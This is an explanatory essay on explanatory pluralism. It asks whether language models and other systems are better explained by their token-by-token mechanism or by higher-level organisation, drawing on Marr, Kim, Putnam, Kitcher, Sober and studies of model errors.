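# Explanatory pluralism: choosing between a system's mechanism and its higher-level organisation

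## Mechanism, organisation and what is to be explained

Explanatory pluralism is the view, in the philosophy of science, that explanations at more than one level can be correct and needed, and that none is best for every question. It matters most for systems that build their products piece by piece. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually writes a word or part of a word at a time, and can produce a sound argument. Evolution changes how common each gene is in a population, and produces animals whose organs work together. We can explain such a product by the mechanism that assembles it or by the organisation that gives it its shape. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether one explanation makes the other unnecessary.

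*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) uses two language models to introduce the problem, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both write by next-token prediction, which means they give a probability to each possible next piece of text (a token), pick one, add it to the text and repeat. The baseball model is very good at saying who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s, but not very good at explaining how to whisk an egg. Next-token prediction cannot explain why its abilities differ from the baking model's, because both models work that way.

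Someone who favours mechanisms can reply that the two models differ in a vast number of internal settings, which belong to the mechanism, so a difference in mechanism does explain the difference in skill. Whether this reply works depends on what counts as the mechanism and on exactly what one wants to explain.

### The explanandum and its contrast

Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum. In *Levels* (2015), the philosopher Carl Craver points out that we explain facts about an elephant, such as why it has large ears or how it circulates its blood, rather than the elephant itself. An explanandum is even more precise when it includes an alternative, as in "why this rather than that".

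Suppose the baseball model answers a question with "Nolan Ryan". It gives that name rather than another pitcher's because of the baseball text in its training and what the network retained of it. It gives an answer rather than a further list of questions, which would also be a plausible continuation of the page, because engineers trained it a second time on questions paired with answers. Next-token prediction is the right thing to cite only when explaining why the name came out in pieces rather than all at once. The three explanations do not conflict, because each addresses a different contrast.

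Explanations can also coexist when they don't answer clearly separate questions. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, give the example of a bushfire. A lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of the fire, and very probably only one is true. On their account, however, a lightning strike and a changing climate can both explain the same fire without being rivals, one at the level of weather and the other at the level of climate. A critic could reply that the climate explains something else, such as why fires of this kind have become more common. Many disputes about levels are about whether two explanations share an explanandum.

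### How a language model learns and writes

A token is a word or part of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "un", "believ" and "able" as examples. Engineers fix the full set of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training begins. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with a numerical weight on every connection between them. A training program, rather than a person, sets these weights by adjusting them in small steps to improve a quantity called the training objective.

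Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the training of a chatbot into two stages. In pretraining the network receives an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, and at every position gives a probability to each token that could come next. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to increase

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

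which is large when the network gave high probability to the tokens that actually followed. Throughout this stage the network sees the true preceding text, never its own guesses. What comes out is a base model, fluent at continuing a page and unreliable at following instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Engineers train it further on prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's output and makes high-scoring output more likely. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that the model selects one token at a time, but the total reward for the whole sequence scales the adjustment for each token. A word near the start of an answer can therefore become more probable because the finished answer scored highly.

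The model's weights don't change while it generates text. The network computes probabilities for the next token, and the program draws one token according to those probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network.

### Three things called "the mechanism"

According to Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, definitions of "mechanism" in the philosophy of science differ more in wording than in content. They describe a mechanism as organised parts whose interactions bring about or constitute a phenomenon. People use the term more loosely for language models, where it can mean the training objective, the procedure that generates tokens one at a time, or the computation inside the trained network. What "it only predicts the next token" means depends on which of these the speaker has in mind.

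As a description of the training objective, the remark is true of pretraining but false of reinforcement learning, where the reward can depend on a whole answer. Even for pretraining, it leaves open how much a network can learn, because an objective defined on single tokens can teach structure that spans many of them. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that a model which minimises next-token error also produces longer stretches of text that are indistinguishable from its training text. If a test could tell the two apart, one could use it to reduce the next-token error further, so no such test exists for a model that has already minimised that error.

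Next-token training can also fail to teach a network to look ahead. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained networks on a small puzzle, a star-shaped map with several arms leading out from a centre. The network receives a list of all the connections and must write the route from the centre to a named goal. The puzzle is easy to solve by starting at the goal and tracing the route back. But during training the network sees the correct route so far, so from any point along an arm it can find the next one by looking up a single connection. Only the first step out of the centre requires looking ahead, and this shortcut leaves too little signal to learn that step. Networks of two different designs failed even on the kind of puzzle they had trained on, though training to predict several tokens in advance helped in some settings. The result is compatible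 with the theorem, because the theorem concerns models that have reached a low next-token error and these networks never did.

A training objective is part of how the network got its weights. No part of it operates while the model writes, so strictly speaking it is not a mechanism of writing.

The output procedure does operate then, and it is the assembling mechanism in the plainest sense: the step-by-step procedure that puts the text together. Applied to it, "it only predicts the next token" is true of most current models and rules out almost nothing. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of any whole text is a product of next-token chances,

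$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

and so, as Bachmann and Nagarajan note, a good enough next-token predictor can reproduce any distribution over texts, a careful human author's included. The procedure does explain some things. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error passes 86 per cent by the two-hundredth token, and a model that writes strictly left to right cannot go back and erase it.

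*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes models that start from a masked or random sequence and refine many positions at once over a series of passes. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) presents a single network that can write either this way or one token at a time. On six tests of programming and mathematics, one version averaged 70.6 per cent when it wrote one token at a time and 69.8 per cent when it filled in tokens in parallel. With the weights held fixed, changing the mechanism that assembles the text hardly affected accuracy. This shows that what a network has learned is separate from how it outputs text, though a model that was not trained for both procedures, as this one was, might not be able to switch without loss.

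That leaves the computation inside the trained network. "It only predicts the next token" describes what this computation produces, but not how. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* cites work by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that the network represents the position in the line along a coiled curve in six dimensions, and in effect rotates such curves to compare the numbers they stand for. No one could have inferred this from the training objective or the output procedure.

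Arguments about language models often slide from one of these senses to another. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because models are trained from start to finish to predict tokens, any beliefs they have must be about statistical correlations between tokens, and any intentions must be to predict tokens. This infers what happens inside the network from its training objective. Millière and Buckner call the general pattern the redescription fallacy. It overlooks post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise "Justaism", the habit of calling models "just" predictors without saying which capacity they lack. The objective is still evidence, since it constrains what a network can learn,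 as the star-shaped puzzle shows. But a claim about the computation needs support from the trained network itself, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* also offers a separate argument based on how models process text.

The baseball and baking models share an output procedure and a kind of objective, but their internal computations differ. Defenders of mechanisms can therefore point to the internal computation as the mechanism that explains why one model is good at baseball. It remains open whether to describe this computation weight by weight or by the organisation the weights produce.

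### Organisation and kinds of level

Functional organisation is the pattern of roles and dependencies among a system's parts or products that lets the whole do what it does. Craver shows why it matters by contrasting organised systems with mere sums. Rearranging the cells of a brain region does not change its mass, but it destroys the region's capacity to process information. Similarly, shuffling the sentences of an argument does not change its word count, but the conclusion no longer follows.

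People commonly call organisation "higher-level", a term with several meanings. Levels of size rank things as larger or smaller, and things at different levels readily affect one another. Craver's example is a five-millimetre louse that attaches itself to a thirteen-metre whale. Levels of part and whole rank a thing only against its own components. A puffin's heart is at a lower level than the puffin but, despite its size, not at a lower level than an elephant. Levels of abstraction rank descriptions of the same thing by how much they leave out. A program and the circuits that run it are related in this way, and it would be odd to say that the circuits cause the program, because the circuits in operation are the program running.

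Genes and organisms differ in level as part and whole, as do tokens and paragraphs, while a network's weights and the algorithm they carry out differ in level of abstraction. An argument that holds for one kind of difference may not apply to the other. A coarser description also does not always provide a new explanation. Robertson and Wilson observe that dropping decimal places from a measurement makes the description less detailed without adding insight.

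### Marr's three levels

The best-known levels of abstraction come from Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision. His example is a supermarket cash register. To understand it, we must ask what it computes and why it performs addition "and not, for instance, multiplication". The reason is that addition fits the rules of shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not change if the goods are reordered or paid for in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these rules define addition, but they don't specify how the machine adds or what it is made of. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the machine's transistors, and two programmers once built an unbeatable noughts-and-crosses player out of wooden Tinkertoys. These are examples of multiple realisation, in which different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level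 function.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why that one? | Addition, because of the rules of shopping | The training objective, such as next-token prediction |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | Arabic numerals, added from the right with carrying | Representations and processes that researchers infer from errors and similarity judgements |
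| Implementation | What carries the steps out? | Wires and transistors | Artificial neurons and the circuits they form |

Ku and colleagues place next-token prediction at the top, the computational level, as the problem that the system solves, whereas Grzankowski and colleagues treat it as the low-level method of assembly. Both placements are reasonable, because Ku and colleagues mean the objective and Grzankowski and colleagues, in that passage, mean the output procedure. Describing the problem at the computational level also helps explain the system's performance. A system shaped by predicting text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even where frequency is irrelevant to the task. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29.

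The fit is imperfect. Post-training changes the objective, so pretraining alone does not determine which problem a finished chatbot solves, and Ku and colleagues grant that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Marr himself thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so that some phenomena can be explained at just one or two of them. The afterimage left by a bright light, for example, is explained by the eye's physical workings. Loose coupling also limits what one can infer about one level from another. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports that two commentaries warn that a match between models and people at the computational level does not show that they use the same algorithm. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that explanations in terms of symbols and rules can remain useful at the computational level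 even if nothing symbolic happens at the algorithmic one.

There are four competing views of cases like these. The first is that the assembling mechanism is a sufficient explanation. The second is that higher-level organisation explains what the assembling mechanism cannot. The third is that organisation is part of the mechanism, and the fourth is that different questions need different levels. The views differ on whether explanations at two levels are ever rivals, what makes one level better than another for a given explanandum, and how experiment and prediction can distinguish organisation that is really in the system from organisation that an observer has read into it.

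## The view that the assembling mechanism is explanation enough

According to the first of the four views, describing how a system assembles its output fully explains that output. This view's counterpart in biology is the gene's-eye view, that competition among genes accounts for evolution. When discussing language models, people usually express the view by saying that a chatbot "just predicts the next token".

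The view's main attraction is completeness. Anyone who has a model's weights, its input text and the random numbers used in sampling can recompute every token it wrote without referring to a belief, a plan or an argument. There is good reason to assume that brains also have a complete physical account, but nobody can check this in detail, whereas a program's computation can be recorded and checked almost in full.

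The view also discourages people from reading minds into machines. People easily slip from "it produced the right answer" to "it knew the answer", and describing a system in terms of tokens and probabilities avoids this. Finally, researchers who started from next-token prediction have foreseen mistakes that nobody would expect of a system that simply "knows how" to do a task.

### The exclusion argument

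Completeness rules out a second explanation at a higher level only when combined with a further principle, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended in his work on mind and body. "Exclusion Excluded", Brad Weslake's chapter in Robertson and Wilson's volume, sets out the problem as four claims. Suppose a headache makes someone reach for an aspirin.

1. Mental properties, such as having a headache, are distinct from physical properties, but the physical ones fix them. Given everything physical about this person, the headache could not have been absent.
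2. Every event has a complete causal explanation in physical terms. Nerve signals and muscle contractions account for the movement of the arm.
3. Some events have causal explanations in mental terms. The arm moved because of the headache.
4. When one set of properties is enough to explain an event causally, no other properties causally explain it.

These claims cannot all be true. The second and fourth imply that the physical explanation of the arm movement is the only one. The first implies that the headache is not a physical property, so it explains nothing and the third claim is false. In Kim's phrase, the headache has "no work left to do". Identifying the headache with a brain state avoids this conclusion but gives up the first claim. The fourth claim, the exclusion principle, also has to exempt causes on the same causal chain. Otherwise, a spark could not cause an explosion if the burning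 fuse was enough to cause it.

The same argument applies to language models. A feature of the network's organisation, such as its tracking of an argument's premises, takes the place of the headache, and the token "therefore" takes the place of the arm movement. The weights and the input are enough to determine both the organisation and the token's probability, so by the exclusion principle the organisation explains nothing.

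However, anyone who uses the exclusion argument to dismiss the organisation of an argument must dismiss next-token prediction too. Weslake observes that if physics excludes psychology, it excludes biology and neuroscience on the same grounds, and only the lowest level would contain any causes. Next-token prediction is not the lowest level of a language model, since it is carried out by arithmetic, which is carried out by transistors. Grzankowski and colleagues ask why someone who reduces chatbots to next-token predictors doesn't go on to call them "number crunchers", since all they do is arithmetic on arrays of numbers.

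### Whether causes at two levels compete

Weslake tests the exclusion principle against James Woodward's theory of causation, which defines causes in terms of interventions. An intervention changes one variable from outside, so that we can attribute any later change in another variable to the intervention. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while we hold the other variables fixed.

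This seems at first to help Kim. To test whether the headache moves the arm, we would apparently have to change the headache while holding the brain state fixed, and the first claim makes that impossible. Michael Baumgartner argued on these grounds that a mental property can never share an effect with the physical property that determines it.

Weslake replies that scientists do not control for variables of this kind. Someone who tests whether temperature affects how fast milk sours does not try to warm the milk while keeping the motion of every molecule the same. On his version of Woodward's theory, two variables belong in the same causal model only if each can be set independently of the other. The headache and the brain state fail this condition, so they belong in separate models. Intervening on the headache changes the arm movement in one model, and intervening on the brain state changes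 it in the other. Both are therefore causes, and the exclusion principle is false.

Elliott Sober reached a similar result for theories on which causes raise the probability of their effects. On such a theory, C is a positive cause of E if

$$P(E \mid C \,\&\, X) \ge P(E \mid \lnot C \,\&\, X)$$

for every set of background conditions X, with a strict inequality for at least one. If X contained the brain state that fixes the headache C, then X could not occur without C and the right-hand side would be undefined. The brain state therefore cannot count as part of the background.

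This reply does not make every higher-level description a cause. A network's tracking of premises causes the token "therefore" only if changing the tracking would change the token, which has to be tested by experiment. Nor would the reply make an immaterial soul a cause. If the brain did not fix the state of the soul, the two could vary independently and would belong in the same model. Given a complete physical account, changing the soul in that model would have no effect.

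The reply is harder to defend for mental states that depend on the world outside the head. Many philosophers think that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. If so, the brain state that moves the body does not determine the belief by itself, and one model can include both. In that model the belief makes no difference to behaviour, because if we hold the brain state fixed and change the surroundings, the belief changes but the behaviour stays the same. Woodward's theory still counts the belief as a cause, because it requires only one model in which the belief makes a difference, and we get such a model by holding the surroundings fixed instead. Weslake thinks this answer works but exposes a weakness in the theory.

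For language models, exclusion is a more serious worry for explanations that cite a model's knowledge than for those that cite its internal organisation. The weights and the input fix whatever organisation there is inside the network, so the straightforward reply covers it. But whether a model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda also depends on where Burundi is, which the weights and the input do not fix.

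### Shanahan's "engineering fact"

Grzankowski and colleagues attribute the "just next token" view to Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and philosophy at Imperial College London. Part of their evidence is a passage in *Talking About Large Language Models* where Shanahan (2022) considers the objection that a large language model (LLM) that solves new reasoning problems must be doing more than predicting tokens. He answers that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does".

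In context, the remark is narrower than it sounds. By "LLM" Shanahan means the bare model, a mathematical function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next one. It produces this output by construction. He finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve unfamiliar problems, and he denies that models do it by pasting together pieces of their training text. He thinks it plausible that a large model acquires a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns. He also explicitly says he is not arguing that a system built on a language model could never merit description in terms of beliefs or reasons.

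He does defend caution about using words such as "know". Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" does not amount to knowing any fact about twinkling. The bare model also has no means of checking anything, whereas a person who names Burundi can look at a map, ask a friend and admit a mistake.

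In one passage, Shanahan goes further and writes that the internal mechanisms of a bare model, "whatever they are", cannot be sensitive to whether the sentences it predicts are true. He infers this from the model's lack of access to the world, without examining the inside of a network. That lack of access is not enough to support his conclusion, because training text contains a great deal of information about what is true, and we have to examine a network to find out whether it picks that information up.

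Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reductionist reading altogether. He regrets having written that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction and would now write "cast as". He also ranks systems by how comfortably the word "belief" fits them. It fits the bare model least, then a simple chatbot, then systems that take in images, retrieve web pages or run code, and it best fits robots that could go and see whether a pot is full of water. Many current products search the web and run code, so on his scale the word calls for less caution with them than with the chatbots of 2022. Shanahan thus holds that next-token prediction correctly describes what one component does, and that people should remember this when they choose their words, but not that it explains everything the component produces.

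### Errors that the training objective predicts

The best evidence for the view comes from experiments on mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrow their approach from biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and retrieves them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on buried food. The birds' memories differ because they have had to solve different problems. McCoy and colleagues take a language model's problem to be predicting the next word (the "autoregression" of the title) in text from the Internet.

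They predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer, where its likelihood should be irrelevant. The reasoning uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output}).$$

Suppose the input is an enciphered message and the output is the decoded text. Only one text fits the cipher, so the first factor on the right should be zero for every other candidate, and the second should not matter. But a network's estimates are rarely exact, so several candidates keep some probability, and the model tends to favour the most ordinary text among them.

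Their main test uses rot-13, a cipher that people use online to hide spoilers. It moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, used another language model to replace some words with improbable ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words of the altered sentences to make a third set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" All three take the same steps to decode. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

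Ten other tasks tested the same idea. One was counting letters, which GPT-4 did better for lists of 30 than for lists of 29. The tasks also tested two related ideas: that models do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and that they do slightly better when the input is likely.

| Task | What varied | GPT-4, favourable case | GPT-4, unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | How likely the answer is | 51% | 13% |
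| Reversing a list of words | How likely the answer is | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | How likely the input is | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the game | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test words correctly, so trouble with spelling does not explain the failures. With a rarer cipher that moves letters twelve places, the model gave a fluent but almost entirely wrong answer, turning "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

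The higher-level statement "GPT-4 knows how to decode rot-13" gives no reason to expect any of this. We would assume that a person who decoded one message could decode the others, because the procedure is the same for all words. An account starting from next-token prediction did forecast both the errors and where they would occur.

Still, the result supports a different claim from the one defenders of the assembling mechanism need. McCoy and colleagues explain the errors by the training objective and the training text, neither of which acts on the model while it writes. They place their analysis at Marr's computational level and do not claim that the network computes the two factors in Bayes' rule. Similarly, explaining a nutcracker's memory by how the bird survives the winter leaves open what happens in its brain.

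People also make errors of this kind. Millière and Buckner point to experiments in which people accept an invalid argument more readily when they find its conclusion believable. We do not conclude from this that people cannot reason, so a tendency to give the familiar answer does not by itself show that a language model has no higher-level process to explain.

### Later tests on reasoning models

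These experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and in most of them it had to answer without working through intermediate steps. AI companies have since used reinforcement learning to train models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on an early model of this kind, the September 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1.

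On ciphers, o1's accuracy rose from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. Even the lower figure nearly matched GPT-4's accuracy on likely sentences. On all four tasks that varied the likelihood of the answer, o1 also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

With o1, the advantage of common tasks over rare ones had mostly gone. Its accuracy was 100 per cent when it made acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when it used the second letters, although the second-letter task took far more tokens. A clear difference in accuracy returned on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order.

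McCoy and colleagues attribute this pattern to two kinds of training. Training for reasoning improved o1's performance on step-by-step tasks, and next-word training, which o1 probably also went through, influenced its errors. They could not tell whether the bias enters as the model writes its reasoning or as it chooses between lines of reasoning, partly because OpenAI had not published the details of how o1 works.

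That preview is now more than two years old, so its scores don't show how large the effect is in the models of late 2026. Millière and Buckner call the evidence on reasoning in language models somewhat mixed. Leading models solve competition mathematics problems that require valid proofs, yet small changes to easy puzzles can make their performance collapse. But the studies they cite for these collapses date from 2023 and 2024, and the results may not hold for newer models. They also report that the written reasoning is not always what makes the answer right, because some models did better after training on chains of reasoning with invalid or nonsensical steps.

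McCoy and colleagues hypothesised that unlikely sentences are harder for models to decode than likely ones. They did not claim that models cannot decode unlikely sentences, so the hypothesis can survive some improvement in the models. Accuracy can reveal the difference only while a model still makes mistakes. Once it makes none, any remaining difference has to show up in effort, as it did with o1's acronyms.

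### The redescription fallacy

Even a permanent bias towards likely text would not imply that prediction is all a language model does. Millière and Buckner warn against this inference, which is known as the redescription fallacy. The full argument is that engineers pretrained the model to predict tokens, so that is all it does, and therefore it cannot reason.

The first step leaves out post-training. Grzankowski and colleagues compare Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but once children played with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and have hardly changed it since, so it is still a water displacer. Chatbots resemble Play-Doh because engineers adjust the weights again in post-training to make the model better at answering questions.

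Shanahan considered this point in 2022 and thought it changed little. On his account, a model after such training still produces likely words, but they are now the likely words that human raters would approve of. Both descriptions fit the same weights, so arguing over what the model "really" is won't settle what explains its output. Shanahan also offers a thought experiment against the fallacy. With an astronomical number of raters and enough time, one could start from random text, reward whatever people liked, and end up with a model about as capable as one trained by prediction. He concludes that the finished model matters more than how it was trained.

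The first step would be wrong even without post-training, because predicting text well can require a network to do other things. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that a model can learn arithmetic from lines such as "17 + 34 =", because the next token is the sum. The same computation can then be correctly described as both predicting the next token and adding.

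The second step, from prediction to an inability to reason, is no sounder than the first. Millière and Buckner describe a network that learned to follow chains of assignments in short programs, where one variable takes its value from another, which takes its value from a third. The network relied on shortcuts early in training but later acquired a general procedure that worked the same way for any of the variables. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on its internal states. The result shows that a network can learn a general rule from statistical training, although a small network trained on a formal task does not show that chatbots reason.

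The fallacy also leaves out the system around the model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that "just autocomplete" describes how engineers train base models, but rejects it as a complete account of what the resulting systems can do. When a product runs code or searches a database and feeds the results back to the model, each call is still next-token prediction, but the whole loop can work as a controller that makes decisions.

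A careful defender of the view can appeal to the whole computation inside the trained network instead of the training objective. That version is complete and commits no fallacy. But nobody could have worked out from GPT-4's weights which messages it would fail to decode, and the successful predictions were based on the objective, which this version leaves out. A full description of the computation would also include any higher-level organisation it has, so saying that the system is "just" this computation would not rule anything out.

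The training objective still helps to explain what a model does. Millière and Buckner accept that facts about a model before training can settle some questions, since mathematicians can prove that a network of a given design can't solve certain problems unless it works in steps. To explain why GPT-4 failed on shuffled sentences rather than ordinary ones, we have to mention that ordinary sentences are far more common in the text it learned from. McCoy and colleagues compare this to the human spine, which evolved in animals that walked on four legs. That history helps to explain why people get lower back pain, though it doesn't explain how they walk.

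## The view that higher-level organisation explains what the assembling mechanism cannot

Defenders of higher-level organisation grant that the assembling mechanism produces everything in a system's output, but deny that it explains everything about that output. For example, a valid argument stays valid when someone translates it into another language, because its validity depends on how the steps fit together rather than on which words came out in which order. Philosophers argued for this view decades before large language models existed, using examples about pegs, rabbits and chromosomes.

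### Pegs, foxes and chromosomes

Hilary Putnam imagined a board with two holes, one round and an inch across, the other square with one-inch sides. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. The geometric explanation is that the peg's face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide for the round hole, and that the peg and board are both rigid. In principle, one could also list every particle in the peg and the board and calculate what happens. Putnam thought this calculation would give the right result without explaining it, because it buries the peg's size and shape in irrelevant information. It also doesn't show that a steel peg of the same size would have behaved the same way.

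In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg points out that one could instead say the calculation does explain the result, just not in a revealing way. Putnam also argued that the laws of a science like economics depend on conditions that are accidental from the point of view of physics, such as the existence of capitalism. Lugg answers that the same is true within physics. To get Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's, even approximately, we have to add that the sun is much heavier than the planets and that the planets are all far apart. Similarly, nobody can work out what a language model will write from the rules of arithmetic without its weights and prompt, but adding these doesn't make the account any less mechanical.

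Alan Garfinkel's example is a rabbit that gets eaten by a fox. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* gives two competing explanations, that there were a lot of foxes about and that the rabbit came within reach of this particular fox. The second leaves out that, with so many foxes around, another would probably have caught the rabbit if it had gone a different way. Putnam quotes Garfinkel's remark that "a good explanation is invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions". The number of foxes passes this test as an explanation of why the rabbit died rather than survived, but we need the encounter to explain why this fox caught it rather than another.

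Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences*, considers a general rule rather than a single case like the peg or the rabbit. Suppose an organism has two versions of one gene, A and a, and two versions of another, B and b. Mendel's second rule is that it passes on the combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab equally often. The rule holds, with some exceptions, for genes on different pairs of chromosomes. When a cell divides to make eggs or sperm, its chromosomes line up in matching pairs and the partners may swap some material. The partners then separate, and each new cell receives one member of every pair. Which member it gets from one pair doesn't affect which it gets from another, so each combination has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼.

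Kitcher argues that adding molecular detail would make this explanation worse. Direct bonds or helper molecules could hold the partners together, and electrical forces or even gravity could pull them apart, without changing the proportions. Someone who splits several pairs of gloves between two boxes, tossing a coin for each pair, will get the same proportions. A molecular account leaves out that cell division is one example of this kind of process, and that any such process has the same result.

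The pairs separate independently because nothing turns all the chromosomes from one parent towards the same side of the cell. Chemistry becomes relevant if we then ask how the cell builds the threads that move the chromosomes, but it doesn't follow that the chemistry belongs in the explanation of Mendel's rule.

Kitcher argues that even a reader who followed every molecular step would be missing something, because those steps don't show that other ways of separating pairs would give the same proportions. He is replying to the objection that we prefer the simpler explanation only because the molecular one is too complex for us to follow.

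### The argument from multiple realisation

Jerry Fodor used multiple realisation to argue that the laws of higher-level sciences don't reduce to those of lower-level ones. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, sets out the argument in general terms. Suppose it is a law of psychology that anything with property P, such as being in pain, comes to have property Q, such as trying to get away. Different kinds of creature might realise pain in different physical states, $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$, which cause different physical states $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_n$ that realise trying to get away. We can then derive the psychological law from the physical ones:

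$$
\begin{aligned}
&A_i \rightarrow B_i \quad \text{for every } i\\
&P \leftrightarrow (A_1 \lor A_2 \lor \dots \lor A_n)\\
&Q \leftrightarrow (B_1 \lor B_2 \lor \dots \lor B_n)\\
&\text{therefore } P \rightarrow Q.
\end{aligned}
$$

Fodor accepted that the conclusion follows, but not that deriving it this way explains why it is a law. He thought such an explanation would have to derive it entirely from laws, and that a statement equating pain with a long list of unrelated physical states is not a law. The Brains Blog's *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* quotes him still defending the argument in 1997. Kitcher raises a related problem about genes, which share no molecular structure that distinguishes them from other stretches of DNA. We could define "gene" by listing every gene that has ever existed, but the list would leave out genes that might have arisen and didn't.

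Sober is unconvinced that a law can't contain a list of alternatives. The law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C covers 101°C, 102°C and so on, and no one objects to it. Fodor's defenders can say that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas the physical states that realise pain work in different ways. Sober accepts this difference but doesn't see why it should stop a statement from being a law.

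Sober argues against Putnam that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. It would be wrong to say that the peg got stuck because it was green, since its colour has no effect on whether it fits. The particles do have an effect, even if most people don't want an account of each one.

Sober also gives an example in which the details are useful. Suppose all cigarettes contain one of two cancer-causing ingredients, $A_1$ or $A_2$. The risk of cancer for smokers in general is then an average of two risks:

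$$P(C \mid S) = P(C \mid A_1)\,P(A_1 \mid S) + P(C \mid A_2)\,P(A_2 \mid S),$$

where $C$ is getting cancer and $S$ is smoking. If half of smokers inhale an ingredient that gives them a 20 per cent risk and the other half inhale one that gives them a 4 per cent risk, the average is 12 per cent, which isn't the risk for either group. The ingredients might also cause different tumours that need different treatments. A doctor who was told only that the patient smoked would be missing something important.

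Sober concludes that higher-level explanations are often more general and lower-level ones often deeper, and that choosing between these virtues is a matter of taste. Although scientists treat a theory's ability to unify many facts as a reason to believe it, in these examples we already believe both accounts and are only asking which explains better.

This reply is more convincing for the peg than for Mendel's rule. Facts about the peg's particles add to the explanation of why it got stuck. But to explain why very different physical processes all produce the same proportions, we have to mention something they have in common, and a list of the processes doesn't do that. Sober regards describing what the cases share as a different task from explaining the law. However, when the similarity itself is what we want to explain, it is hard to see how we could do so without describing what is shared.

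*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* proposes a way for explanations to be both general and detailed. An explanation has a basis, which is a particular fact, and a link, which is a conditional connecting that fact to the outcome. Suppose a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, but would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. The best explanation combines a detailed basis, "Bob coughed", with a general link, "if anyone coughs, the conductor gets annoyed". The general link is better because it contains more information, covering other people's coughs as well as Bob's. On this account, omitting detail is never good in itself, and higher-level terms are not always better. If "poison" just means anything that disturbs an organism's workings, "poison causes death" is less informative than "cyanide causes death".

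### Functions that change

Grzankowski and colleagues give two arguments that language models are more than next-token predictors. One is about function, which they take to be what a thing is designed or selected to do. They say we call a language model a next-token predictor rather than a number cruncher because engineers adjusted the weights in its calculations to make it good at predicting tokens. But in post-training, engineers adjust the same weights to make it good at answering questions, so we should call it a question answerer too.

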